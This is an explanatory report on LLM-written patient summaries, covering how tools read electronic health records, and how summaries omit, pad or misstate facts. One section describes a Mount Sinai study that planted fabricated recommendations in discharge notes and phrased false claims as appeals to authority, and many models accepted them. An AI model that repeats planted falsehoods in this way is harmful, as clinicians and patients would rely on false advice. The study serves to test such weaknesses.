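# Accuracy, omissions and unnecessary detail in AI-written patient summaries

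## AI-written patient summaries and three ways they fail

An AI-written patient summary is a short account of a patient's medical history that software writes for the clinician who is about to treat, hand over or discharge that patient. The software is a large language model (LLM), a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and writes new text in response to instructions and supplied material. It works from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's or clinic's digital file of a patient's notes, results, medications and orders. More than 99 percent of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States had a certified EHR by 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC*, a news report on figures from the federal health IT office. In 2008, fewer than 10 percent had fully electronic systems.

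A good summary saves the clinician a lot of reading. Summaries can fail by including statements that the record does not support, omitting something the clinician needed to know, or burying the useful facts under irrelevant detail.

### Why clinicians want summaries

Hospital records grow with every visit, and little is ever removed. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file when patients reached the emergency department at one academic health system, over 730,968 visits. In 2006, the first year of that system's EHR, the medians were 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 they had reached 359 notes and 58,662 words, the length of a novel, and at nearly one visit in five the chart was longer than *Moby Dick*. Patients admitted to a general ward had even more notes, with a median of 541. These counts understate the full record because they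 exclude laboratory and radiology reports and everything written at other hospitals.

Emergency physicians often take on three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about 20 minutes each for the interview, examination, tests, treatment, calls to specialists and discharge instructions. They can spend a few of those minutes at most on old notes, so they quickly sample the record instead of reading it all. Doctors call this a "chart biopsy."

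Patient records contain a lot of repeated text. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia searched 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Such runs contained 50.1 percent of all the words, and the share rose from 33.0 percent in notes from 2015 to 54.2 percent in notes from 2020. The method misses paraphrases, so the true figure is probably higher. Clinicians have a sensible reason to copy, since facts left in old notes are likely to be missed. But copying makes the record longer and can spread a mistake to too many places for anyone to correct.

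Clinicians outside the emergency department have more time to review charts, but not much. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent over five minutes reviewing each chart. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* gives a national average of 1.1 hours of chart review for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, on top of 2.3 hours of documentation. Complicated patients take far longer. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians each worked through three complex cases and averaged a little over 24 minutes per case, with a range of 9 to 57 minutes.

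Steinkamp and colleagues argue that a clinician who gives up on a bloated record may repeat a treatment that another doctor has already tried, or miss a test result that needed follow-up. Their argument is general, and they do not count cases. In Stanford University's *AI lets clinicians ‘chat’ with medical records*, the hospital physician Jonathan Chen gives the example of a patient who comes to the emergency room with chest pain. The admitting doctor needs to know which medications the patient was taking, their side effects and any previous operations. Patients who transfer from other hospitals may bring that history as a packet of several hundred pages.

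### The tools and how widely clinicians use them

The most common product is the chart summary, which condenses a patient's history from earlier notes and data for a clinician to read before or during care. Epic Systems, whose EHR leads the American market, includes one called Insights in Art, its set of AI tools for clinicians. Epic said in early 2026 that clinicians were using Insights over 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records* (Trang, 2026) reports the same figure from an Epic spokesperson, for inpatient and outpatient summaries combined. This is Epic's own count of uses, and clinicians may not have read every summary closely or acted on it. In August 2026 Epic announced another tool, Ergo Visit, which compiles and summarises a patient's data for an outpatient appointment. *Epic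 targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to go live with it.

The hospital course summary is the narrative part of a discharge summary and describes what happened during the stay. Its next reader is often a family doctor or nursing home physician who was not there. Clinicians who use Epic's Art complete discharge summaries 20 to 30 percent faster, according to company data reported by TechTarget. Nurses also use the technology to summarize the shift, or the stay so far, for the colleague who takes over.

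Newer tools let clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in their own words. Stanford Health Care built one called ChatEHR, into which a doctor can type a question about the patient's allergies, latest cholesterol result or last colonoscopy, or ask for a summary of the whole chart. It began with a pilot group of 33 clinicians. By mid-January 2026, Trang reported, 1,450 of the roughly 7,000 clinicians with access were using it. Penn Medicine has a newer and smaller equivalent, and its *Chart Hero* describes a test phase with over 50 users in January 2026 and more than 1,000 outputs in the first three months. People mostly asked it for a patient's history of diagnoses and treatments, for help in preparing for a new patient, or for a general summary, so many of the answers are in effect chart summaries. Epic began piloting spoken questions about the chart at Tampa General Hospital in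 March 2026, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026). By September, ChatGPT for Healthcare also had an Epic integration, which Bruce (2026) discusses in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*.

The best national figures on hospitals come from the American Hospital Association's technology survey. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025, weighted to represent the country. They found that 33 percent of hospitals used AI to summarise charts for nursing handoff, 26 percent for transitions of care, such as a move to another facility, and 34 percent to generate "discharge summaries for patients". That survey phrase could cover both the clinical document and the handout a patient takes home. Hospitals could select more than one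 use, so these groups overlap. The survey had no item for chart summaries before a visit.

Some form of generative AI was in use at 77 percent of the hospitals. Richwine and colleagues call this more than double the 2024 rate, but that comparison slightly overstates the growth. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported the earlier figure, 31.5 percent, which covered only models integrated with the EHR. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61 percent, still nearly double in one year.

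A hospital can own a tool that few of its doctors use, so surveys of clinicians are a useful second measure. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and early February 2026, 28 percent of physicians said they used AI to generate chart summaries. That was up from 12 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*. Pennic's *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (2026) describes a study by the health IT research firm KLAS in which 30 percent of nurses used AI for shift and stay summaries. The nurses' figure needs more caution because it comes from 12 organisations that all run Epic and whose clinicians were already happier than average with their EHR. Even there, fewer than a quarter of the clinicians who had taken up AI tools agreed that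 they had received adequate training in how to use the output, according to KLAS's own account, *AI Insights from the Arch Collaborative 2026* (Anderson, Beyer and Blauer, 2026).

### Three kinds of failure

To check a summary, a reviewer first breaks it into claims, small factual statements that can each be checked alone. "Takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation" contains four claims, one each for the drug, dose, frequency and reason. The reviewer then compares each claim with the source record, which means everything in the EHR that the summary could have drawn on, including anything the model wasn't given.

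An unsupported claim is one that the source record does not back up. Some unsupported claims are hallucinations, which describe something that appears nowhere in the record, such as a penicillin allergy that no note, letter or allergy list mentions. The rest are inaccuracies, which contradict the record, such as a warfarin dose of 5 mg when the medication list has 2 mg. A reviewer can confirm an inaccuracy by comparing the summary with the relevant passage, but has to search the whole record to confirm a hallucination.

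A statement in a summary can be supported by the record and still be false. If an old note wrongly records that a patient has diabetes and ten later notes copy it, a summary that repeats the diagnosis will pass a check against the record. This is a realistic possibility because so much of a typical record is copied text.

An omission is clinically important information that is in the source record but not in the summary. For example, a radiologist may recommend a repeat scan of a lung nodule in six months, but the summary of that admission doesn't mention the nodule. Because every summary leaves out most of the record, anyone counting omissions must first judge salience, which is how strongly a fact deserves to be included. A surgeon and a family doctor may judge it differently for the same patient.

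Unnecessary detail is true content that is irrelevant to the reader's task, repeated, or longer than it needs to be. An example is a childhood ear infection mentioned in a summary for a hip surgeon. One such sentence does little harm, but a summary full of them no longer saves the reader much time.

*Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk et al., 2026) reviewed 32 studies of clinical summarisation. Half of them analysed inaccuracies, omissions or hallucinations, but the review found that definitions and methods varied widely. One study's "hallucination rate" may therefore include wrong doses that another study counts separately. Only one of the 32 studies explicitly analysed the risk to patients.

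### A test of Epic's built-in tool at UC San Diego

Kahl and colleagues found all three failures when they tested a chart summary tool that Epic had built into its EHR. UC San Diego Health ran the test as a safety assessment before deployment. In August and September 2024, ten physicians, six from emergency medicine and four from primary care, used the tool in a test environment to summarize recent patients' real records. The tool drew on hospital discharge summaries and physicians' notes from emergency and outpatient visits, and users could choose which notes to include. It sent these documents to the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with one fixed prompt.

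The physicians had to give the vendor a structured rating of each summary and could add a free-text comment. They rated 208 summaries, 133 positively and 75 negatively, and commented on 147. Two physicians trained in informatics then independently sorted the comments under 11 headings. Their agreement was substantial by convention, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (the statistic corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

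| What the comment concerned | Count | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: accurate or relevant | 71 | None |
| Missing information | 46 | Omission |
| Token limits and other technical limits | 27 | Mostly omission |
| Formatting | 23 | None of the three |
| Confusing information | 20 | None of the three |
| Irrelevant information | 17 | Unnecessary detail |
| Too long | 6 | Unnecessary detail |
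| Hallucination or erroneous information | 5 | Unsupported claim |
| Slow to generate | 3 | None of the three |
| Redundant information | 2 | Unnecessary detail |
| Possible bias | 1 | Omission |

The counts add up to 221 because one comment could raise several points. For the same reason, they are not error rates, so 46 remarks about missing information do not mean that 46 of the 147 summaries lacked information.

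One of those remarks concerned a patient whose doctors were assessing her for a kidney transplant. The summary did not mention the assessment, although it was in a note that the tool had summarised. The 27 comments about technical limits mostly describe a different cause of omissions. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and output together, and one physician complained that this had restricted the summary to two notes. The single comment about bias also concerned an omission. The summary had left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, for which her medication had changed, and the physician wondered whether the model gave less weight to women's symptoms, though one case is not enough to tell.

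Complaints about unnecessary detail were fewer, 25 in all. A summary for a patient's colonoscopy mentioned her bunions, hay fever and chicken pox. Another gave the same adverse drug reaction twice, from two different notes. One physician thought five sentences could have been shortened to two. The confusing summaries do not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of failure. For example, one jumped from migraines to a routine women's health examination, and the reader could not see why.

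Only five comments reported hallucinated or erroneous information, but one of those errors could have affected treatment. It concerned the severity of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Severity strongly influences whether the patient needs a new valve. The article gives conflicting accounts of the error. The physician commented that the cardiology note had "severe" and the summary had "moderate", but Kahl and colleagues reverse the two grades in their discussion. The physician had the chart open, so the comment is the better evidence, and on that reading the summary understated the disease. The study classifies this case as a hallucination, but it is more strictly an inaccuracy, because the record contained a grade and the summary contradicted it. The physician also noted that the summary omitted the earlier heart ultrasound reports reviewed in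 the progress note.

Kahl and colleagues conclude that omissions may be a larger threat than hallucinations. The counts are consistent with this, 46 against 5 even before the token limits, but they are not very reliable because physicians volunteered these comments and nobody checked the summaries claim by claim. A plausible false statement could therefore have gone unmentioned, as could a missing fact, which Kahl and colleagues consider harder to notice. Both numbers are probably too low, and the study gives no way to tell by how much. The vendor's ratings are even less reliable, because some summaries that physicians had marked as positive came with criticisms in the free text.

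With only ten physicians, all at one health system, one or two fussy reviewers could also shift the totals. The model's age is a bigger limitation. GPT-4's first version was 17 months old when the test began and is now several generations behind. The median emergency chart that Patterson and colleagues measured in 2022 was about 98,000 tokens long, twelve times what this tool could take in. Kahl and colleagues cite a window of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1, which is itself no longer new. A window of that size would probably eliminate many of the 27 technical complaints. The smaller window does not explain the kidney transplant case, though, because that note had fitted. Kahl and colleagues attribute some of the omissions to the fixed prompt, which asked for the same summary whether the reader worked in an emergency department or a primary care clinic. They advise physicians to treat the summary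 as a starting point when time is short and to keep reviewing the chart themselves.

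## Which parts of the record the model reads

Other software collects text from the EHR, adds instructions and sends both to the LLM as a single prompt. The model does not browse the chart itself, as a doctor would. A fact missing from the prompt can reach the summary only by a lucky guess, so some omissions arise before the model writes anything.

Summary tools differ widely in how much of the record they use. The Epic tool that Kahl and colleagues tested in 2024 used a few notes the user had picked. Stanford's ChatEHR can assemble a timeline covering several years, as Shah, Ambers and colleagues explain in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (2026).

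### Choosing notes and dates

Epic's 2024 tool could not read every type of note. If a physiotherapist recorded that a patient kept falling and no physician repeated it, the summary could not mention the falls. Picking notes by hand is also awkward for someone who wants a summary because they haven't read the notes.

ChatEHR opens with a menu where the user selects data sources and a time range. Stanford added these controls in response to feedback from its pilot. A one-year range will exclude a severe reaction to an anaesthetic three years ago unless a later note mentions it, while a ten-year range will add unnecessary detail about illnesses that resolved long ago. Shah and colleagues write that good results depend on how well the user chooses the data and phrases the question, and that most of their users still have little experience with generative AI.

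### Adding results, medications and outside records

The EHR stores laboratory values, vital signs and medication orders separately from the notes, so developers must decide whether to add them. Epic's tool for drafting hospital course summaries left most of them out in the version that a Dutch academic hospital tested in April 2025. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), the model received demographic data, the principal problem, the problem list, coded clinical events and certain types of note in date order. Laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings were included only if a clinician had written them into a note. The prompt would therefore omit a dangerously low potassium result that nobody had written about, and if a doctor had mistyped the value, it would not contain the correct one.

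Missing information can make models less accurate when they answer medical questions, which is a different task from summarising. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), accuracy fell most when the researchers left out physical examination findings and laboratory results.

ChatEHR can use laboratory results, medication orders, diagnostic reports and records from other organisations. Over half of its sessions use outside records, and a third use every available type of data. One pilot user described a lymph node biopsy that remained undiagnosed after almost 70 immunostains, which help identify the type of tumour. ChatEHR found a diagnosis of sarcomatoid squamous cell carcinoma in outside records, and further review then settled the case. A tool that read only local notes would probably have missed that diagnosis.

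Once outside records were available, users immediately expected scanned documents too. Penn Medicine's Chart Hero tool searches scanned documents and images, among other sources.

More types of data do not guarantee a better summary. In 2024, Stanford ran two small pilots before it built ChatEHR's chat interface. One summarised a year of notes for patients due at an ear, nose and throat clinic, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. The other drafted nurses' shift summaries from medications, measurements and flowsheets (the grids in which nurses chart observations), and one in eight was usable. The tasks and reviewers also differed, so the data alone may not explain the gap. Shah and colleagues concluded that each task needed its own data retrieval.

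### When the record does not fit

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can read and write in one request. The window in Epic's 2024 tool held 8,192 tokens, shared between the notes and the summary, so a longer summary left less room for notes. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, the notes from a patient's most recent hospital admission averaged 5,598 words. At a conservative 1.3 tokens per word, that is over 7,000 tokens, so one admission could nearly fill the window. Users of the Epic tool had to leave out any notes that did not fit.

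The Dutch hospital's version had a context window of 128,000 tokens, and most hospital stays fitted into one request. Even that window would be too small for much of the work at Stanford, where only about 35 percent of ChatEHR queries involve fewer than 120,000 tokens and the largest timelines reach 20 million.

ChatEHR chooses a model based on the number of tokens in the text. If the text exceeds that model's window, the software splits it into chunks, sends them to the model in parallel and combines the responses. This keeps old notes from being dropped, but it can separate facts that belong together. For example, if one chunk contains the start of a warfarin prescription and a later one contains the decision to stop it, the response to the earlier chunk may list warfarin as a current drug. The combined answer will then be wrong unless the last step resolves the conflict. Shah and colleagues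 do not measure how often this happens. They describe the handling of time as an unsolved problem but do not attribute this problem to splitting.

Another approach is retrieval, in which the software searches the record for passages that seem relevant to the user's question and gives the model only those. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe such a system inside Epic at a European university hospital, where 1,028 people used it over five months. It searches structured patient data and both internal and regional clinical documents, and summarising was among the most common uses. If the search misses a relevant passage, the model doesn't receive it, and the reader can't distinguish the resulting omission from one with another cause.

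Retrieving selected passages can still work better than sending the model the full record. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025), models answered better from the most relevant passages than from the full notes, and smaller models gained most. Retrieval also made models better at recognising that the record did not contain an answer. The full notes worked better for questions about how a patient's condition had changed over time, which is a large part of what a chart summary has to describe. Retrieval is also harder for a general summary, because "summarise this patient" gives the search little to look for.

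### Attaching the instructions

The last part of the prompt is the instructions. A fixed prompt like the one in Epic's 2024 tool can cause unnecessary detail as well as omissions. The Dutch hospital's version also had one prompt for all specialties. Epic keeps the prompt's text secret, but Mehri and colleagues outline its instructions, which were to include clinically relevant events, limit routine detail and avoid inferences that the documents did not support.

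ChatEHR combines the user's question with a standing set of instructions. Stanford chose these from three drafts by testing each with five questions on each of ten patient records and having a physician score the 150 responses. Under the chosen instructions, the model must use only facts in the supplied notes and must not fill gaps with assumptions or general medical knowledge. If the answer is missing, the model should explain that the information is absent or may fall outside the selected dates. This warning is useful to someone who asks about a specific item, such as a colonoscopy, but someone who asks for a general summary may not get it because they haven't named the missing item.

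| | Epic's chart summary tool, 2024 | ChatEHR, since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Discharge summaries, emergency and outpatient physicians' notes | Notes, orders, medications, results, reports, outside records |
| User's choice | Individual notes | Data sources and time range |
| Capacity | 8,192 tokens, including the summary | Timelines of up to 20 million tokens |
| If the text is too long | User leaves notes out | Software splits the text and combines the responses |
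| Instructions | One fixed prompt | Standing instructions plus the user's question |

### What Epic's tools read in 2026

Epic's current summaries draw on more of the record. According to Hackensack Meridian Health's notice to clinicians, *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026), Outpatient Insights runs 36 hours before an appointment and summarises notes from past visits, including those from other organisations. An emergency visit the day before the appointment could therefore be missing, unless the software refreshes the summary. The inpatient version provides a "Patient Story" for new patients and summarises notes and recent events.

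Epic's *AI for Clinicians*, an undated product page, describes the outpatient input as "recent notes and external data" and says the summary will include references to the notes behind each detail. Akron Children's' *From Notes to Knowledge*, a set of conference slides, gives the period covered as three years. That limit could exclude a ten-year-old's premature birth unless a note from those three years mentioned it. Epic has also described Insights more broadly as bringing together information from across the chart. Neither Epic nor these two hospitals specify the model or the size of its context window.

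Epic sells separate tools for separate jobs. Shah and colleagues, who built a competing system, object that a pathologist cannot use Epic's tools to summarise a chart before reading a slide. Epic's plans for 2026 included a more general tool, a conversational search across notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*.

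### Why a larger window is not enough

A larger context window fits more of the record, but the model still has to find and use the right facts. At UC San Diego, the summary left out the kidney transplant assessment even though the note had fit in the window. Kahl and colleagues warn that larger windows are slower, cost more and can add confusion. Cost is a minor obstacle at Stanford, where the average query is 16 cents. Most responses there take under 20 seconds. The largest records take up to 50 seconds, most of which the software spends assembling the chart.

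*ObGynLongBench* (2026) tested models on clinical decisions based on long patient histories, grouping the cases into four bands by length. Accuracy fell steadily from the shortest band to the longest. The researchers also had a second model, called an LLM judge, compare each model's reasoning with the evidence that should have supported it. All six models assessed this way made less use of that evidence as the histories grew. This suggests that they overlooked facts in the longer histories, though harder decisions may also have lowered accuracy, since longer records often belong to sicker patients.

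How much accuracy drops on longer records depends on the model. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested question answering on records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. The Poro-2 models, which have a nominal limit of 8,192 tokens, were substantially less accurate on the longer records. The patients also differed between the length groups, so the results reflect the mix of cases as well as record length. Even the longest of these records was far shorter than a typical ChatEHR query.

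Position may matter as well as length. Researchers have known since 2023 that language models can miss facts in the middle of a long text while finding those near either end, a problem called "lost in the middle". If the software arranges notes by date, the middle might mention a drug that a doctor stopped two years ago. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) tested this on patient records. Models given the full record succeeded on only 6.7 percent of the items that depended on information in the middle.

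That figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 17 percent, and is consistent with two successes in 30 attempts. Two standard ways of selecting passages did no better, at 3.3 and 0 percent. Basu's method, which selects text to suit the question, reached 25.3 percent across all items. Its success on the middle items dropped by 23.8 percentage points when it selected text without the question. This suggests the method may work poorly for general summaries, which have no specific question.

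Models do much better in developers' own "needle in a haystack" tests, where they must find one sentence hidden in a very long text. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites reports of 100 percent success for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wherever the sentence lay in a million tokens, and over 99 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Both models are now old, so simple retrieval from long text is no longer a serious obstacle for the best systems. But a planted sentence often looks out of place, and the model is told what to look for. A patient summary requires the model to pick out many ordinary facts, judge which ones matter and work out which are still true. The clinical results are a better guide to that task, though none of them measures summaries directly. ChatEHR's summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each by Stanford's estimate, even though it had access to the whole timeline.

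### Errors already in the record

A summary can repeat a mistake from the record, and copied text is a common source of such mistakes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied progress notes from a medical intensive care unit in Oregon. The copied share of trainee doctors' notes rose from 42 percent in 2017 to 56 percent in 2022.

One reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 notes with orders, radiology reports and medication records. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86 percent of the notes had at least one. Most were missing details, such as an antibiotic the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. In 58 cases the text was out of date. One note described a patient as improving and about to stop dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, when the patient had since worsened and restarted it. Another included "No new imaging", copied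 from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-ray studies in the past 24 hours.

Grattan and colleagues did not check newly typed text, so they cannot say whether copying produces more errors than typing. They found that outdated statements were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text and in notes written later in a patient's stay. A hospital course summary also saves the most reading when the stay is long.

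A summary tool has trouble with copied text because the copy carries a new date. "No new imaging" appears current, and the model can detect the error only if the prompt also includes the radiology reports. Repetition may make the problem worse. If five notes repeat an old plan and one records the change, the model may give more weight to the five, even though the doctor needs the note that records the change.

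Problem lists can mislead in a similar way. Clinicians maintain these lists of a patient's diagnoses largely by hand, and a resolved condition stays on the list until someone removes it. The hospital course tool in the Dutch study received the problem list along with the notes. If the list still includes "acute kidney injury" from an earlier admission, the model may present it as a current problem. If a recent note describes normal kidneys, the model can report either one, report both or point out the conflict. A doctor might resolve the conflict by checking the latest blood test, but that tool did not receive blood tests separately.

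Summaries can also inherit errors from earlier AI-written notes. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee uses the term "laundered history" for a mistake that enters one note and then appears as established fact in the next AI summary. Lee argues this without giving figures. A case from the same workshop shows how it could begin. The rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany and her patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, an immune-suppressing drug, because of serious side effects, but an AI scribe, which drafts notes from recorded consultations, wrote "Continue tacrolimus." If a doctor signed such a note without correcting it, a later summary could repeat the instruction, and checking the summary against the note would not reveal the error.

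### Falsehoods planted in discharge notes

In a study published online by *The Lancet Digital Health* on 9 February 2026, Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues tested whether models accept false medical statements. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, the team took real discharge summaries from MIMIC, a research database of hospital records, and added one fabricated recommendation to each. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice.

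The researchers varied the wording as well as the source. Each claim appeared once in neutral language and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as an appeal to authority, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*. Mount Sinai says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, whereas HealthExec says it covered 20 models and over 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models.

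The models accepted false claims in about 32 percent of cases overall, according to the trade press report *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* (Open Source For You). The rate was almost 47 percent for the altered discharge summaries and 9 percent for the Reddit myths. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while rates for other models reached 63.6 percent. Formal clinical language may have made the false advice more convincing, but the two sources also contained different claims, and some Reddit myths may have been easier to recognise.

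The 47 percent figure does not estimate how often patient summaries repeat errors. In one of the study's prompts, a supposed senior clinician endorsed a claim and asked whether the model considered it medically correct. A summary tool instead has to report what the record contains, and ChatEHR's instructions tell the model not to use outside knowledge. A model that would reject the cold milk advice if asked about it might still include it in a summary. Many errors in real records are also more plausible than the cold milk advice. For example, if a patient stopped taking tacrolimus last month but the only note in the prompt lists it as a current medication, medical knowledge can't reveal the error.

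## False statements and checking them against the record

Some false statements in a summary come from errors in the record, as could have happened with the mistaken tacrolimus note. The model introduces others even when the record is correct and it receives the right passage. A reader with enough time can find the model's errors by comparing the summary with the record, and hospitals have begun to use software that makes the same comparison for hundreds of summaries.

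### Kinds of unsupported claims

Most of the errors that Stanford found in ChatEHR's summaries were distortions of something real, not the outright inventions that people tend to associate with LLMs, such as an operation that never took place. Shah and colleagues describe a manual review of errors from the July 2025 pilot. Most were events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or care plans that the model had inferred incorrectly.

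A summary that lists events in the wrong order can mislead even if every fact in it is right. Suppose a patient developed a rash on Monday and started amoxicillin on Tuesday. A summary that puts the antibiotic first suggests an allergy, and later doctors may avoid penicillins unnecessarily.

Shah and colleagues give an example of a wrong number, a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. If the test were potassium, the true value would be at the bottom of the normal range and the false one at the top. Models can also produce numbers that nobody recorded. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwanese hospitals that sometimes gave an average body temperature that was not in the source record. Even a correct average can hide a fever, since readings of 36.5 and 39.5 degrees average 38. The developers told the model not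 to introduce new values and had nurses check every note, but they still considered the risk unacceptable. The software now displays the vital signs directly.

Crediting an action to the wrong person can change its meaning. If a patient's daughter reports that he has stopped taking his blood thinner, and the summary attributes the decision to his cardiologist, the next doctor will think he stopped on medical advice. A plan that the model has inferred can do similar harm. In ChatEHR's case, the model confused tests for a lung problem with tests for a heart problem, so a reader could assume that somebody was already investigating the patient's heart.

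Summaries can also misstate how severe or how certain a condition is. At UC San Diego, aortic stenosis went from "severe" to "moderate". Stanford's checking instructions give the example of a "probable diagnosis" that becomes "definite". A doctor who reads that pneumonia is definite has less reason to look for another cause of the patient's cough.

Studies disagree about whether inaccuracies or hallucinations are more common. ChatEHR's summaries had about twice as many inaccuracies as hallucinations. In a Stanford pilot of AI-drafted hospital course summaries, the medical news and reference service epocrates reports rates of 20 percent for factual mistakes and 2 percent for made-up content. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found the reverse. Of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 42 percent contained hallucinations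 and 10 percent contained inaccuracies. GPT-4 is now an old model, but definitions may explain part of the difference. A reviewer could call a plan that nobody made a hallucination because it isn't in the record, or an inaccuracy because it differs from the plan the doctors did make.

The errors in Kornblith's study had an average score for potential harm of 0.57 out of 7, and only three scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher.

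### Why a model gets it wrong with the right text in front of it

An LLM writes one token at a time. It calculates which tokens are likely to come next, given the prompt, the words it has already written and the patterns it learned in training, and the software picks one. Usually the notes make the correct fact the most likely continuation. But nothing in this process checks the fact, so the model can write a phrase typical of similar patients instead of what happened to this one.

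*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits this explanation. A 77-year-old man had an infection of the bile ducts and went into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The AI-written summary said doctors put him on a ventilator because his shock was worsening. According to the nursing notes, doctors had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. Shock often leads to intubation, so the false reason was plausible, and the shock, the intubation and the procedure were all real.

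Shortening a record creates many opportunities for this kind of error. Notes often list events with no stated connection, but a summary joins them with words such as "because" and "after", each of which adds a claim. The AI-written summaries in the VeriFact experiments had a median of 164 words, about half the length of the doctors' own. One of them listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram, then stated that these tests showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. Read literally, this includes the echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart, among the tests that ruled out the eye infection.

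A model may also draw conclusions that are not in the notes. In a 2024 pilot study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, two models summarised 50 detailed medical notes. GPT-4o gave incorrect information in 21 summaries and Llama-3 in 19, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The researchers said that GPT-4o made "bold, two-step reasoning statements" while Llama-3 tended to report details as written. Even so, TechTarget reports that Llama-3's summaries contained 26 cases of incorrect reasoning, 18 inconsistencies about medical events and one error of chronology. Both models are several generations old, so the kinds of error are more informative than the counts.

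Clinical shorthand can also lead to false statements. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a tool in Nairobi that advises clinicians rather than summarising records, but also has to interpret their notes. Reviewers found hallucinated content in 50 of the tool's 1,469 responses. Fourteen of these involved misidentified drugs or abbreviations, such as "FGC", which the clinician used for "fair general condition" and the model interpreted as "female genital circumcision". Eight contradicted the clinician's note. One response stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the note did not mention hydration. A summary could similarly report a normal finding when the record contains no examination.

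Training may teach models to add unsupported facts. A doctor who writes a hospital course summary also draws on conversations at the bedside and with colleagues, so the summary contains statements that no note supports. A model trained on many such summaries, each paired with the patient's notes, can learn to add unsupported statements of its own. Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which researchers gave models further training on hallucination-free discharge summaries. The models then made substantially fewer factual errors and kept the clinical content.

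These causes may also explain why inaccuracies and hallucinations in Kornblith's study were most common in the "Plan" section, which sets out what should happen next. Many conditions have a standard treatment that will have appeared often in a model's training data. If the doctors decided on something else, or had not yet decided, the standard treatment is still a likely continuation of the text.

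### How claim-by-claim checking works

A general impression of a summary is a poor guide to its accuracy, because false sentences read as smoothly as true ones. The usual alternative has four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Search the record for passages that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether those passages support the claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

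VeriFact split the summary of the man with the bile duct infection into 30 claims and found support for 27, a score of 90 percent. It labeled two others "Not Supported", the reason for intubation and a history of cardiomyopathy (a disease of the heart muscle). The retrieved passages did not mention the last claim, that the patient had arrived with vomiting.

This score gives every claim equal weight, so the vomiting counts as much as the heart disease. It also ignores omissions, so a summary of one true sentence would score 100 percent.

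Mistakes can occur at each step before the division. If the software splits the sentence about the echocardiogram too literally, it produces a nonsensical claim that no passage could support. If the search misses the one note that mentions cardiomyopathy, a true claim will look made up. The passages VeriFact retrieved for this patient described extensive heart trouble, so a doctor would want to look further before deleting the diagnosis.

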